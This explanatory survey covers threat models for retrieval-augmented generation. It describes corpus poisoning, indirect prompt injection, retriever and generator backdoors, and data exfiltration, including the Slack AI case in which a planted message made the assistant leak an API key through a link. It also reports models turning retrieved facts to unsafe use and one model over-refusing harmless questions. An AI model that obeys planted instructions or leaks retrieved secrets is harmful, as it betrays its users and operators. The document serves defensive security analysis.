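# Threat models for retrieval-augmented generation: the attacker model and the attack catalogue

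## How a retrieval-augmented system works and what a threat model for it states

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a language model and a collection of documents. A program finds the passages that seem most relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them. Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, and it is now used in company knowledge bases, healthcare and online shopping, among other areas. A language model alone has only what it learned in training. RAG is appealing because an operator can add or replace documents without retraining the model.

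This design also lets people attack the system without direct access to the model. Someone who gets a document into the collection may change what other users read, and someone who can only ask questions may extract documents meant for others. A threat model for a RAG system is a written statement of what the operator wants to protect, from which attackers, under which assumptions and against which attacks. Writing one requires some knowledge of how the system works.

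### From document to answer

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi et al., 2026) divides the work of a retrieval-augmented system into an offline phase, before users ask questions, and an online phase that runs for each question.

Offline, the operator acquires documents, perhaps by crawling a website or exporting a wiki. A script splits each document into passages, pieces short enough to store and retrieve one at a time. An embedding model then turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. A database stores the vectors, and this is the index. The passages together make up the corpus, D = {d₁, …, d_N}. (Formal treatments usually call each dᵢ a document. The difference matters for counting, because one long file may become dozens of passages that compete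 for retrieval separately.)

Online, a user sends a query q. The embedding model, E, turns the query into a vector too, and the retriever, R, scores every passage by a similarity function σ and returns the k best. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write this step as

R(q, D) = Top_k { σ(E(q), E(dᵢ)) : i = 1, …, N }.

A common choice for σ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Some systems rerank the candidates before settling on the final k. Ordinary code then assembles the prompt, a single text with the developer's instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question, and the generator G, a large language model, produces the answer:

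y = G(q, R(q, D)).

Notation varies a little. Tran and colleagues give the developer's instructions their own symbol, while *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) merges the query and the passages into one "augmented query". The short form above omits the developer's instructions, but the prompt still includes them.

This example of the arithmetic uses four passages, k = 2 and two-dimensional vectors, although real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more. The query "How do I reset my password?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Every vector has length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching components. For d₁, this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

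| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| d₁: "To reset your password, choose 'Forgot password' at sign-in." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| d₂: "Passwords must have at least twelve characters." | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| d₃: "To reset the office router, hold the button for ten seconds." | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| d₄: "The cafeteria opens at eight." | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

The retriever returns d₁ and d₂, and the other two passages have no effect on the answer. If someone adds a fifth passage with the vector (0.96, 0.28), it scores 0.94, takes second place and pushes d₂ out of the prompt, although nobody edited or deleted d₂. The new passage only has to beat d₂'s score of 0.80, and a million cafeteria notices in the corpus would not change that threshold. The score does not depend on whether the passage is true or who wrote it. Palanisamy and colleagues consider the packing of the prompt an underexplored weak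 point, partly because space is limited and each passage that gets in can keep another out.

### The two trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted place to a more trusted one. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) singles out two in the RAG pipeline.

Outside documents cross the first boundary when they enter the corpus. An attacker may have written them, and they stay in storage, so one upload can affect the answers to questions people ask weeks later. Nouyep and colleagues split indexing into acquisition, preprocessing and vector indexing for this reason. Only acquisition handles outside material directly, so an attacker who wants to disturb the two later steps has to go through an earlier one.

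Retrieved text crosses the second boundary when it enters the prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs it. An instruction in a retrieved document reaches the model as the same kind of text as the developer's own instructions. Hiding instructions in content that the system will retrieve is called indirect prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the mixing of instructions and data among the trust problems that RAG creates, along with the uncertain origin of retrieved text, and warns against relying on natural-language formatting alone to distinguish instructions from data.

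A planted passage has an effect only if it crosses both boundaries, so one that no query ever brings into the top k does nothing. A defender can therefore block it at either boundary, though researchers have so far mostly chosen the later one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 64 attack papers and 56 defence papers by where the main action takes place. In 42 of the attack papers the attacker acts on the corpus before retrieval, but only 4 of the defence papers put their main control at that stage.

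Both boundaries concern text entering the system. Corpus content also leaves the system in its answers, and Arzanipour and colleagues identify the last step of the pipeline as the point where retrieved text can leak word for word. An attacker can exploit this just by asking questions, without planting any text.

### The help-desk assistant

The running example is a fictional but typical company help-desk assistant. Its corpus holds 100,000 text passages from support tickets, which anyone can file, and a wiki, which staff can edit. Customers and staff share the same assistant and index. The retriever uses a public embedding model and returns k = 5 passages. The generator runs in a provider's cloud. The assistant has no tools, so it cannot issue a refund or send an e-mail, and it keeps no memory of earlier conversations.

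Text crosses the first trust boundary through the ticket form and the wiki's edit page, and anyone can submit a ticket. Only 5 of the corpus's 100,000 passages reach any one prompt, but the retriever picks them by similarity, so a ticket worded to match a question competes in practice with only the few passages on the same topic. Because the index is shared, a customer's question can also retrieve a wiki page written for staff. The embedding model is public, so an outsider can measure how similar a draft ticket is to a likely question before filing it. The lack of tools and memory helps the company, because the system can't act on a bad answer and anything that persists after a conversation must be in the corpus.

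### Threat model, attacker model, catalogue and probe

NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a system, an application or a piece of data. This definition is broad enough to cover almost any careful document about security. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) require more. They treat a threat model as part of the defence itself. It states the conditions under which the defence should hold and exactly what the defence guarantees, typically through assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, they point out, a security claim is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. They were writing about classifiers fooled by doctored inputs, but the argument also applies to RAG.

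No experiment can settle whether a vendor's RAG product "resists poisoning" until the vendor states how many passages an attacker can plant, who supplies them, and which questions they target. Without those details, if a critic replaced the entire corpus and got false answers, the vendor could reply that the claim was never meant to cover that. If the critic tried again with ten planted passages, the vendor could object that ten is unrealistic.

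Security engineers usually divide what needs protecting into three categories, which the U.S. Code defines in *§ 3552. Definitions*. Confidentiality means upholding the authorised limits on who may see information. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Availability means that people can access and use information promptly and reliably.

Integrity needs a slightly broader definition in a RAG system. A false ticket filed through a public form makes the system's answer wrong without changing any existing record. Xu and colleagues therefore count as an integrity attack anything that pushes the system to produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chose.

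An attacker model is the part of a threat model that specifies one attacker's objective, target, access, knowledge and budget. For the help desk, the attacker might be a person who has no staff account, can file five tickets, knows the embedding model but has never seen the wiki, and wants customers who ask about refunds to receive a wrong telephone number. A threat model normally includes several attacker models, because different attackers, such as a customer and a dismissed employee, can do different things.

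An attack catalogue is a structured list of attacks, not specific to any one system, with their preconditions, effects, evidence and identifiers. Nouyep and colleagues built one from 43 publications, with 38 attacks and 41 risks, and added rules that narrow the risks to a given deployment according to six properties: the type of RAG, who controls ingestion, network exposure, memory, where the language model runs, and whether the system can take actions. For the help-desk assistant, the rules remove five risks that need a knowledge graph or images and one that needs memory. Of the 35 that remain, three confidentiality risks are marked as worse because an outside provider processes the data. But none of the six properties covers whether one index serves readers with different permissions, which is arguably the most important fact about this assistant for confidentiality. The filtered catalogue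 is a good first list, but somebody who knows the system still has to write the threat model.

A probe is a red-team test that carries out one catalogued attack under a stated attacker model. In a red-team test, testers stage an attack on their own or a client's system. The term "probe" is already used in language-model testing, where *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source scanner in which each probe sends prompts designed to elicit a single kind of vulnerability and separate detectors score the replies. In a RAG system, the tester may instead have to plant a passage, wait for indexing and then ask an innocent question. The definition includes the attacker model because the outcome depends on how much the tester could plant and what the tester knew.

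The attacker model determines which attacks in the catalogue apply, because it rules out any whose preconditions the attacker cannot meet. Each remaining entry provides a method for probing the system, and the result is evidence for or against a claim in the threat model. If the attack succeeds despite a claim of protection, the operator has to change either the system or the claim. New research enters this process through the catalogue, since a newly published attack may suit an attacker whom the operator described a year ago and thought harmless.

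A probe's result means very little without the attacker model. Xu and colleagues compare two published attacks. PoisonedRAG succeeds 97% of the time on a standard set of questions, with five planted passages per question and an attacker who knows each question beforehand. Topic-FlipRAG, which shifts the stance of answers across a topic and does not need the exact questions, reaches 0.49 on its own measure. These figures don't show which attack is stronger, because they measure success at different tasks by attackers with different advantages.

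### Which risks belong to RAG

Language models have many security problems unrelated to retrieval, so a RAG threat model needs to limit its scope. Xu and colleagues count a risk as in scope if external knowledge carries the threat, opens an entry point that a model with only a prompt lacks, or materially amplifies the threat by making it more persistent, more transferable or wider in reach.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get round the restrictions on what the model will write. If a customer types one into a help-desk assistant, the attack is out of scope, because the prompt box would exist without a corpus and the attack doesn't use one. Xu and colleagues leave out JailbreakBench, a benchmark of prompt-only attacks, for this reason. The company still has to deal with jailbreaks, but in its threat model for the language model. An instruction hidden in invisible text on a web page that the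 assistant indexes is in scope, because it reaches the model through the corpus. A customer asks something harmless, the retriever returns the page, and the instruction enters the prompt.

Whether an attack is in scope depends on its path, not on its wording or who is typing. Jailbreak text that an attacker plants in a document is in scope, but the same text typed by the user is not. A customer's request that the assistant repeat the passages in its prompt is in scope because it targets the corpus. The source of the information also matters when the output is the same. If the assistant discloses someone's home address, the leak is a RAG risk if the address came from a ticket, but a general language-model risk if the model memorised it in training.

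"Materially amplifies" is the hardest part of the test to apply, and it may bring even a plain jailbreak into scope. Nouyep and colleagues cite an experiment in which retrieval increased unsafe outputs in 8 of 11 models, even with safe documents. If harmless passages make a model more likely to comply, a typed jailbreak may owe some of its success to the corpus. An operator can check by running the same jailbreak with and without retrieval. A large difference brings the attack into scope for that system, though how large is a matter of judgement.

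## The attacker's objectives and targets

An attacker's objective is the security property the attacker seeks to violate: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Attackers with different motives can share an objective. A fraudster and a bored teenager may both want the help-desk assistant to give out a false telephone number, and the same control would stop both. One technique can also serve different objectives. NIST lists indirect prompt injection under several, because a hidden instruction can make a model give false answers, refuse requests or disclose confidential data. NIST also adds a fourth objective for generative systems, misuse enablement, which means deliberately getting around the owner's restrictions on a system's use. A RAG threat model can treat this as an integrity violation, since the system produces output its operator meant to prevent.

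### A statement that a test can settle

A tester can check in an afternoon whether an attacker can make the assistant give answer A to question Q. An objective such as "the attacker corrupts answers" is hard to test, because the assistant also gives wrong answers when nobody is attacking it. A vendor's claim that its product "resists poisoning" is just as hard to test.

A full statement of the attacker's objective includes the security property, the target, the success criterion and the resulting harm. For a company's help desk, the property might be integrity and the target might be the question "What number do I call about a refund?" The attack succeeds if the answer presents the attacker's number as the company's in at least eight of ten fresh conversations. The harm is that callers read their card details to a fraudster.

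The words "presents as the company's" matter because a response can mention the attacker's phone number without endorsing it. *SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language benchmark of attacks on RAG systems, scores three of its four attack tasks by looking for attack keywords in the response. This takes little effort, and in the paper's tests it agreed with human judgement about 96 to 100% of the time. But if the help-desk assistant answered, "Don't call this number, customers have reported it as a scam," a keyword count would record a success for the attacker.

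The statement should include the harm because a success rate alone doesn't show how much a success matters. An attack that sends one caller in ten to a fraudster is much more serious than one that gives one in ten the wrong cafeteria hours. Nouyep and colleagues link attacks to harm in their catalogue by requiring every attack to generate at least one risk and every risk to affect at least one of the three properties. They follow ISO 27005, a standard for managing information-security risk, and treat a risk as a threat that exploits a vulnerability and has an impact on an asset. In the refund example, the violation happens inside the system, but the asset is the customer's money, which the company's engineers may never have considered theirs to protect.

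### Fixed and aggregate targets

An attacker's target can be fixed or aggregate. A fixed target is a query, answer or record that the attacker chooses before the attack begins. An aggregate target is an effect over many queries or records that the attacker does not know in advance. Five hundred questions chosen beforehand are therefore five hundred fixed targets, not an aggregate one. For example, an attacker may want customers who ask about refunds to receive a wrong number. The target is fixed if the attack only has to work for one chosen wording of the question, and aggregate if it has to work for any wording customers use.

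In an integrity attack, an attacker with a fixed target wants the assistant to give a chosen answer to a chosen question, while one with an aggregate target wants to move its answers on a topic in a chosen direction. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to keep the assistant from answering a particular question or make it fail on a larger share of questions. In a confidentiality attack, the attacker wants a particular record or fact, or as much of the corpus as possible.

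| Property | Fixed target at the help desk | Aggregate target at the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | "What number do I call about a refund?" gets the attacker's number | Answers about repairs, however customers word the question, favour one outside repair shop |
| Availability | "How do I cancel my subscription?" gets a refusal | The share of billing questions that the assistant declines to answer rises from 2% to 20% |
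| Confidentiality | The attacker learns whether a named customer has filed a complaint | The attacker collects as many customers' e-mail addresses as possible, no matter whose |

The two kinds of target need different measurements. Let D be the clean corpus, D′ the corpus after the attack, and y_D(q) the answer to question q. With m chosen questions qᵢ and wanted answers aᵢ, the attack success rate is

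ASR = (1/m) · (number of i for which y_D′(qᵢ) gives aᵢ).

For an aggregate target, a tester needs the distribution P of questions that users really ask and a score s for each answer, say from −1 for hostile to the repair shop to +1 for favourable. The effect is the change in the average:

Δ = E_{q∼P}[s(y_D′(q))] − E_{q∼P}[s(y_D(q))].

The same formula covers availability if s is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. For confidentiality, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting how much of the corpus an attacker can recover and how many queries it takes. They also want researchers to specify integrity threats by a claim and the victims' query distribution P, as in "make entity X look financially healthy". This takes more work than testing a list of questions, because the tester has to estimate P from real logs and run the clean system for comparison.

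An attack that works well on one kind of target can work poorly on another. PoisonedRAG is very effective on questions known beforehand, but in the experiments of *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) it shifted the average stance of answers across a topic by only 0.09 with one generator and 0.10 with another. The paper's own attack, built for whole topics, shifted it by 0.26 and 0.24. The comparison comes from the same paper as the stronger attack, but the result is unsurprising because PoisonedRAG's planted passages target particular questions.

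### Why a defence can pass one test and fail the other

A fixed-target integrity test usually has a right answer. If five planted tickets give one refund number and the official wiki page gives another, a defence can detect the contradiction or check the number against a trusted list. A question such as "Where should I take my laptop for repair?" has no reference answer. Tickets that praise one shop need not contradict anything in the corpus, and each may look like an ordinary ticket. Xu and colleagues point out that defences that pool retrieved passages assume that malicious ones stay a limited minority, and that defences that filter passages often assume that poison looks abnormal. A topic-wide attack with fluent, plausible text may break the second assumption without producing an answer a fact-checker would mark as false. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend auditing together a system's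 answers to many questions about the same claim.

How well a filter protects confidentiality depends on whether the attacker wants a specific passage or any passage. Suppose a filter prevents leaks of 99% of the help desk's 100,000 passages, and its failures are random. An attacker who wants one customer's ticket has a 1% chance of getting it, while an attacker who will take anything can collect up to 1,000 passages, given enough questions.

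Good average behaviour doesn't protect a fixed target. If an attacker controls the assistant's answer to only one of 10,000 different questions, such as the one about refund numbers, average behaviour barely changes.

### How much research addresses aggregate targets

Xu and colleagues labelled the target in each of the 135 papers they surveyed. They found aggregate targets in 31 of 64 attack papers, but in only 2 of 56 defence papers and 1 of 15 evaluation papers.

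The review team searched five literature databases for work first made public between May 2020 and April 2026, requiring a RAG term and a security term in the title or abstract (one database allowed only title searches). The searches returned 17,256 records. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, screened titles and abstracts, then full texts. Expert reviewers selected papers that added something distinct, such as a new mechanism, threat setting or control, and three more were found by following citations. The selected papers were then labelled by objective, target and the part of the system they concern. The team has published these labels and its screening records.

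The reviewers looked for distinct contributions and would probably have left out another variation on the same fixed-target attack, so 31 of 64 is a poor estimate of the share of all RAG attack research that studies aggregate targets. But the same rule should also have favoured unusual defences, so selection can't easily explain why only two defence papers address aggregate targets. The labels describe each paper's aim, so the other 54 defences might also work against a topic-wide attack, though there is little evidence either way for most of them.

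### Hard cases for the definition

Advertising is a hard case for the definition because it can be entirely true. A customer might truthfully write in a ticket, "After two failed repairs here I went to the shop on Mill Road, and they fixed it in an hour." Liang and colleagues describe an attack they call a soft ad, in which annotators insert a promotion into a genuine news passage, sometimes mentioning the product alongside a government body or another respected name. The attack in *FlippedRAG* (2025) shifts the generator's answers toward a chosen opinion by raising the share of passages with that opinion among the retriever's top three results.

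Both are attacks under Xu and colleagues' broad definition of integrity, because the attacker chose the content that the system produces. That definition would cover much ordinary marketing too. NIST's definition also requires the system to misperform against its intended objectives. By that definition, the Mill Road ticket is an attack only if the company intends its assistant to be neutral about outside repair shops, or not to recommend them at all. An operator who hasn't decided this can't say whether the ticket did any damage, and the threat model is a good place to record the decision.

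A refusal can reduce availability even when the software is running normally. An assistant may reply within a second that it cannot help, but the customer still hasn't got the information. Liang and colleagues plant a passage, disguised as a safety warning, that contains a false claim that the rest of the evidence is distorted and an instruction to refuse. They note that people easily mistake the resulting refusals for the system's own limitations. A tester can separate the two by asking the same question with and without the planted passage, and by counting only questions that the clean corpus can answer. The test has to cover the whole system, because if planted text pushes the right wiki page out of the top five results, the generator correctly reports that it lacks the answer, but the customer still doesn't get the information.

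Honest sources can also contradict each other. Suppose one wiki page lists a 14-day return period, a newer page lists 30 days, and the assistant quotes the old one. An attacker might want this wrong answer, but it isn't an attack if nobody had that objective. However, an outsider who notices the old page can make the wrong answer more likely by filing tickets that quote the page accurately.

Accidental contamination can be harder to distinguish from an attack. Suppose a customer reports a scam e-mail and pastes the whole message into a ticket, including the scammer's telephone number. Weeks later, the assistant retrieves the ticket and gives the number to someone else. This doesn't fit NIST's definitions, which all involve an attacker who seeks to interfere, because the customer was trying to help and the scammer had never heard of the assistant. But a fraudster could file the same ticket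 to get the assistant to give out the number. Since intent may not show in the text, any control based only on the text has to treat both tickets alike.

### Unsafe answers from an untouched corpus

The best-known evidence of harm without tampering is an experiment in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), cited by Nouyep and colleagues. Retrieval increased unsafe responses in 8 of the 11 language models tested. Each model answered 5,592 harmful questions from existing safety benchmarks, first without retrieval, then with five retrieved paragraphs and an instruction to use only those, and then with the paragraphs and permission to use its own knowledge as well. BM25, a standard method based on matching words, retrieved the paragraphs from English Wikipedia, which was split into about 20 million paragraphs. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each response was unsafe.

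With retrieval, Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. An and colleagues found unsafe material in only 5.3% of the sets of retrieved paragraphs. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for five of the models when they could use only the documents.

| Model | No retrieval | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
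| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

A model is much more likely to give an unsafe response when the retrieved documents are unsafe, but such documents are so rare that about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses came with safe documents. In a sample of these cases, An and colleagues found that models put harmless facts to harmful use, such as by turning an article on police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from their training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. Gemma-7B's apparent safety is misleading, since it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given.

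It is less clear how far this generalises. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the team counted a document as unsafe only if two judges agreed, so some doubtful ones were counted as safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran a more controlled test in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, with five small open models and 346 harmful questions. They gave the documents to the model directly, which removed the retriever's influence. Documents containing the harmful answer raised the rate of unsafe responses in every model. Documents on the same topic but without the answer raised it clearly in one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and slightly in another, while the other three stayed near their rate without documents or fell below it. Random documents gave the safest results of all, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the increases. The exact rates also depend on the judge, because pairs of automated judges agreed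 only moderately to substantially, with kappa from 0.47 to 0.66 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Safe documents can make a model less safe, but an operator has to test the particular model to find out whether they do.

It is debatable whether this belongs in a threat model. An and colleagues state a threat model in which a user seeks forbidden content by asking for it directly. That user has bad intentions but plants nothing and uses no trick, which hardly fits NIST's idea of deliberately circumventing a restriction. A customer who innocently asks how to remove a swollen battery could also receive dangerous instructions through the same weakness, but an attacker model can't describe that customer, who has no attack objective. A threat model that includes every harm of this kind becomes a general list of things that might go wrong, which makes its claims about attackers hard to find.

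Leaving the finding out altogether would be worse, because many operators will assume that a clean corpus gives safe answers, and a threat model should state such assumptions. The finding also affects how testers measure real attacks. If a model gives unsafe responses to 9% of a set of questions with a clean corpus and 12% after poisoning, the attack accounts for about 3 points, but a tester who never ran the clean system would attribute all 12 to it. Harms without an attacker therefore fit best among the threat model's assumptions and baseline measurements, apart from the attacker models. The honest contradictions in the wiki and the pasted scam e-mail can go there too.

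## The access an attacker has to each part of the system

Access is what an attacker can read, add, change or delete at each component of the system. An attacker who wants the help-desk assistant to give out a false refund number needs a way to add that number to the system, and one who wants a customer's address needs a way to extract it. Access is separate from knowledge, since an attacker can know exactly how an embedding model works and still be unable to alter the company's copy.

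Each kind of access allows different attacks. Someone who can read the wiki can copy it, and someone who can add to it can plant a false page beside the true one. Someone who can edit it can change a number on the official refund page, leaving no true version to contradict the false one. Deleting the page about cancellations harms availability without adding any false text.

### The access matrix

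The matrix below covers five possible attackers on the help desk. The company rents its vector store, the database that holds the index, from a host whose other customers, or tenants, use the same servers. One of the company's administrators has an ordinary staff account and full rights over the store. The supplier in the matrix is the provider that runs the generator.

| Component | Anonymous customer | Employee | Another tenant | Generator's provider | Database insider |
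|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents | add tickets | read; add; change and delete wiki pages | none | none | same as employee |
| Ingestion scripts | none | none | none | none | none |
| Vector store | none | none | none, if isolation holds | none | read, add, change, delete |
| Retriever | send questions | send questions | none | none | send questions |
| Prompt template | none | none | none | read | none |
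| Generator | send questions | send questions | none | read, change | send questions |
| Answers and logs | read own answers | read own answers | none | read all prompts and answers | read own answers, and any logs in the database |

The cells show the direct access that each person's role gives them. A customer has no direct access to the vector store, but the ingestion scripts copy every new ticket there within a few minutes, so anyone who can add a ticket can also add a passage. The provider has no direct access to the source documents, but it reads every passage that the retriever puts into a prompt. An operator can fill in the direct permissions first, then follow the data from row to row to find indirect access.

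The tenant's column is correct only if the host keeps its customers' data apart. If one search omits the company filter, the tenant's access to the vector store changes from "none" to "read". The tenant's staff can also file tickets, and when they do, the customer's column applies to them too.

The entries in the supplier's column depend on which supplier is the attacker. The publisher of the embedding model could alter the model before the company downloads it, but would see none of the company's data afterwards. A firm that sells document-splitting software could change the ingestion scripts, which no attacker in this matrix can do.

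Outsiders can reach the vector store only through the documents they submit, but the database insider can write straight into it and skip every check at ingestion. The insider also doesn't have to write text that resembles a question. A vector store keeps each passage's vector alongside its text, and someone with full rights can pair any text with any vector. If the insider stores the vector of the refund question itself next to a false telephone number, the passage gets a cosine score of 1, the highest possible. Recomputing the vectors from the stored text would expose the mismatch. (Reading the store is dangerous too, even for someone who copies only the vectors, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct text from them.)

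### Insert-only access

Research on corpus poisoning usually gives the attacker much less access than this. Tran and colleagues describe insert-only access, where the attacker can add crafted documents to the corpus but cannot read or delete existing ones. A customer with a ticket form fits this description. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes an attacker who can write a few documents into an open or crowd-sourced knowledge base.

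An insert-only attacker has to compete with the true page, which stays in place. Some defences rely on that page still being there. Mohanty and colleagues built one that, among other checks, reranks passages by trust and compares the answers of three language models. The attack succeeded 13% of the time when one in five retrieved passages was false, and 42% of the time when two in five were. An employee who edits the official page removes the true passage that such a defence needs. Mohanty and colleagues therefore list RAGShield, a defence against insiders' edits, as addressing a different threat from injected documents.

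An attacker who can only insert passages can imitate deletion by pushing a page out of the top k, as the fifth passage did to d₂ in the password example. The page can be retrieved again once someone removes the planted passages, whereas the company needs a backup to restore a page that was actually deleted.

Tran and colleagues illustrate insert-only access with a corpus collected from public sites such as Wikipedia, a common example that doesn't fit the definition. Anyone can read Wikipedia, and on most pages a visitor can also rewrite or remove existing sentences. Another editor may soon undo the damage, but a crawler that visits before then will copy the altered page. A threat model for such a corpus should assume that the attacker can read the text and, for short periods, change it.

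### Writing without an account

None of this requires an account on the system. Filing a ticket, sending an e-mail or editing a public page can be enough if the system indexes the result. The programmer Simon Willison describes a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks against software from Atlassian, which makes support-desk and project-tracking tools. An outsider files a support ticket containing malicious instructions. When an employee later uses an AI tool on the ticket, the instructions run with the employee's privileges. The stolen data can then appear in the same ticket, where the outsider can read it.

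An attacker can sometimes get text into the system through an employee. A member of staff who pastes a repair shop's leaflet into the wiki has, in effect, given the shop write access for as long as the page stays up, probably without realizing it.

An attacker who can only send queries can sometimes still add data to the system. Tran and colleagues cite MINJA, an attack that uses only queries to plant malicious records in an AI agent's memory, which is possible because the agent saves records of its own interactions. The help-desk assistant has no memory, but the company would open a similar route if it began adding solved chats to the corpus.

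An operator can look for these routes by sampling passages from the index and asking, for each one, who could have caused that text to be there. This works better than starting from the list of user accounts, which will miss all of these routes.

### Four attacker types and the missing right to write

Arzanipour and colleagues sort attackers into four types by combining two levels of model access with two levels of prior knowledge. A black-box attacker can query the system and observe its outputs. A white-box attacker has full or partial access to the internals, including the retriever's weights, the document embeddings and the generator's parameters. A "normal" attacker has no prior access to the models' training data or the retrieval documents, while an "informed" one has seen part of them, perhaps through a leak.

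| | No prior knowledge of the data | Partial or full knowledge of the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
| **White-box** | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

Arzanipour and colleagues rank the Unaware Observer as the weakest attacker and the Aware Insider as the strongest. The order of the other two depends on the attacker's goal.

The grid suits confidentiality attacks, because an attacker who already holds some of the documents, or can inspect their embeddings, can more easily find out what else is in the corpus. Arzanipour and colleagues define membership inference as working out whether a given document is in the corpus, and their definition allows any of the four types of attacker. They assign typical leakage attacks to the two observers.

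Their definition of poisoning does not mention the types. It starts from a set of crafted documents, D_poi, and forms a new corpus:

D′ = D ∪ D_poi.

The attack succeeds for a trigger query q* if the retriever returns at least one crafted document:

R(q*, D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅.

The union sign presupposes that the attacker has write access, and neither axis of the grid shows which attackers have it. Suppose the help desk accepts tickets only from customers with a service contract but lets everyone chat with the assistant. If a customer with a contract and a customer without one both know nothing about the models or the corpus, both are Unaware Observers, but only the one with the contract can file a poisoned ticket. An engineer at the generator's provider who has studied the model and read thousands of retrieved passages is an Aware Insider, the strongest type, yet can't file a ticket.

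Nouyep and colleagues summarise one of the grid's axes as API-level versus knowledge-base access, which could suggest that the grid covers write access. The closest axis in the original paper is about what data the attacker has already seen, which doesn't imply that the attacker can change it.

Model access can still help a poisoner. Arzanipour and colleagues also define a version of the attack that uses trigger words, in which the attacker searches for a document whose embedding is as close as possible to the query's. A copy of the embedding model makes that search much easier, but the attacker still needs a way to get the document into the corpus.

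The definition has two other limits. It covers only added documents, so it excludes an employee who rewrites or deletes a page, although Arzanipour and colleagues introduce poisoning more broadly as modifying the contents of the knowledge base. It also counts an attack as successful when the document is retrieved, even if the generator ignores it, so a probe for the refund attack would have to check the answer as well. The grid is easy to repair by adding a third axis for write access, ranging from no access, to adding documents, to changing and deleting them.

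### Reading a model and modifying it

The threat-model table in Tran and colleagues' survey comes closer to a full access matrix. It lists access to the corpus, the retriever and the generator separately, with insert-only access to the corpus and either black-box or white-box access to each of the two models. A researcher can use it to describe an attacker who adds documents, knows the retriever's internals and can only query the generator.

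Its weakness is that it defines "white-box" in two ways. In the table, the term means unrestricted access to a model's parameters, architecture and other internal details. The accompanying text also includes the ability to fine-tune the model or modify it directly. This second definition combines reading parameters with modifying them, which are powers that different people hold.

An attacker who tunes a ticket's wording on a downloaded copy of the help desk's public embedding model only needs to read the model, and the company's own copy doesn't change. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG does this with HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to find the word substitutions that most improve a passage's ranking. The attacker may also retrain the downloaded copy, but this doesn't affect the help desk unless someone installs the retrained model there.

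Other attacks do need an altered model in the victim's system. TrojanRAG trains a retriever to return the attacker's passages whenever a query contains a trigger, and BALD fine-tunes a generator to behave unsafely when retrieved text contains a trigger. Tran and colleagues also cite an attack that tampers with fine-tuning so that special prompts make the system leak retrieved documents, with success rates of up to 94%. The models' publishers, a contractor who fine-tunes a model for the company, or someone able to replace files on the company's servers could alter the help desk's models in these ways.

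Different kinds of access call for different controls. Comparing a model file's checksum with the one its publisher lists will catch a swapped file, but it won't stop an attacker from reading the genuine one. An operator can make that attacker's work harder by training a private embedding model and keeping it secret, though this doesn't protect against the contractor who trained it. An operator who sees a high success rate "under white-box access" should therefore check which kind of access the experiment assumed.

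Tran and colleagues distinguish reading a model's parameters from modifying them when they discuss backdoors, which are attacks that stay dormant until a trigger appears. In a test-time backdoor, the attacker cannot modify parameters but plants documents that are retrieved only when a query contains the trigger. In a training-time backdoor, the attacker builds the trigger into the retriever or the generator. Phantom and AgentPoison assume white-box access to both models, but they are test-time attacks because the attacker only reads the parameters. The threat-model table would be more useful if it made the same distinction.

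Tran and colleagues take "black-box" access to a retriever to mean that the attacker can typically see the ranked documents it returns. A help-desk customer sees only the finished answer, which reveals less.

### Slack AI: an account and a public channel

*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2024, shows how much an attacker could do with ordinary write access. Slack AI answers employees' questions using messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. In the demonstration, the victim had saved an API key (a secret code that lets a program use a service) in a private channel. The attacker belonged to the same workspace but could not read that channel, so they created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there.

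When the victim asked for the key, Slack AI retrieved both the private message and the attacker's message. Its answer contained a link with the key in its web address, and clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's server. The victim never had to join the public channel. The answer cited only the victim's private channel as its source, which would have made the attack hard to trace.

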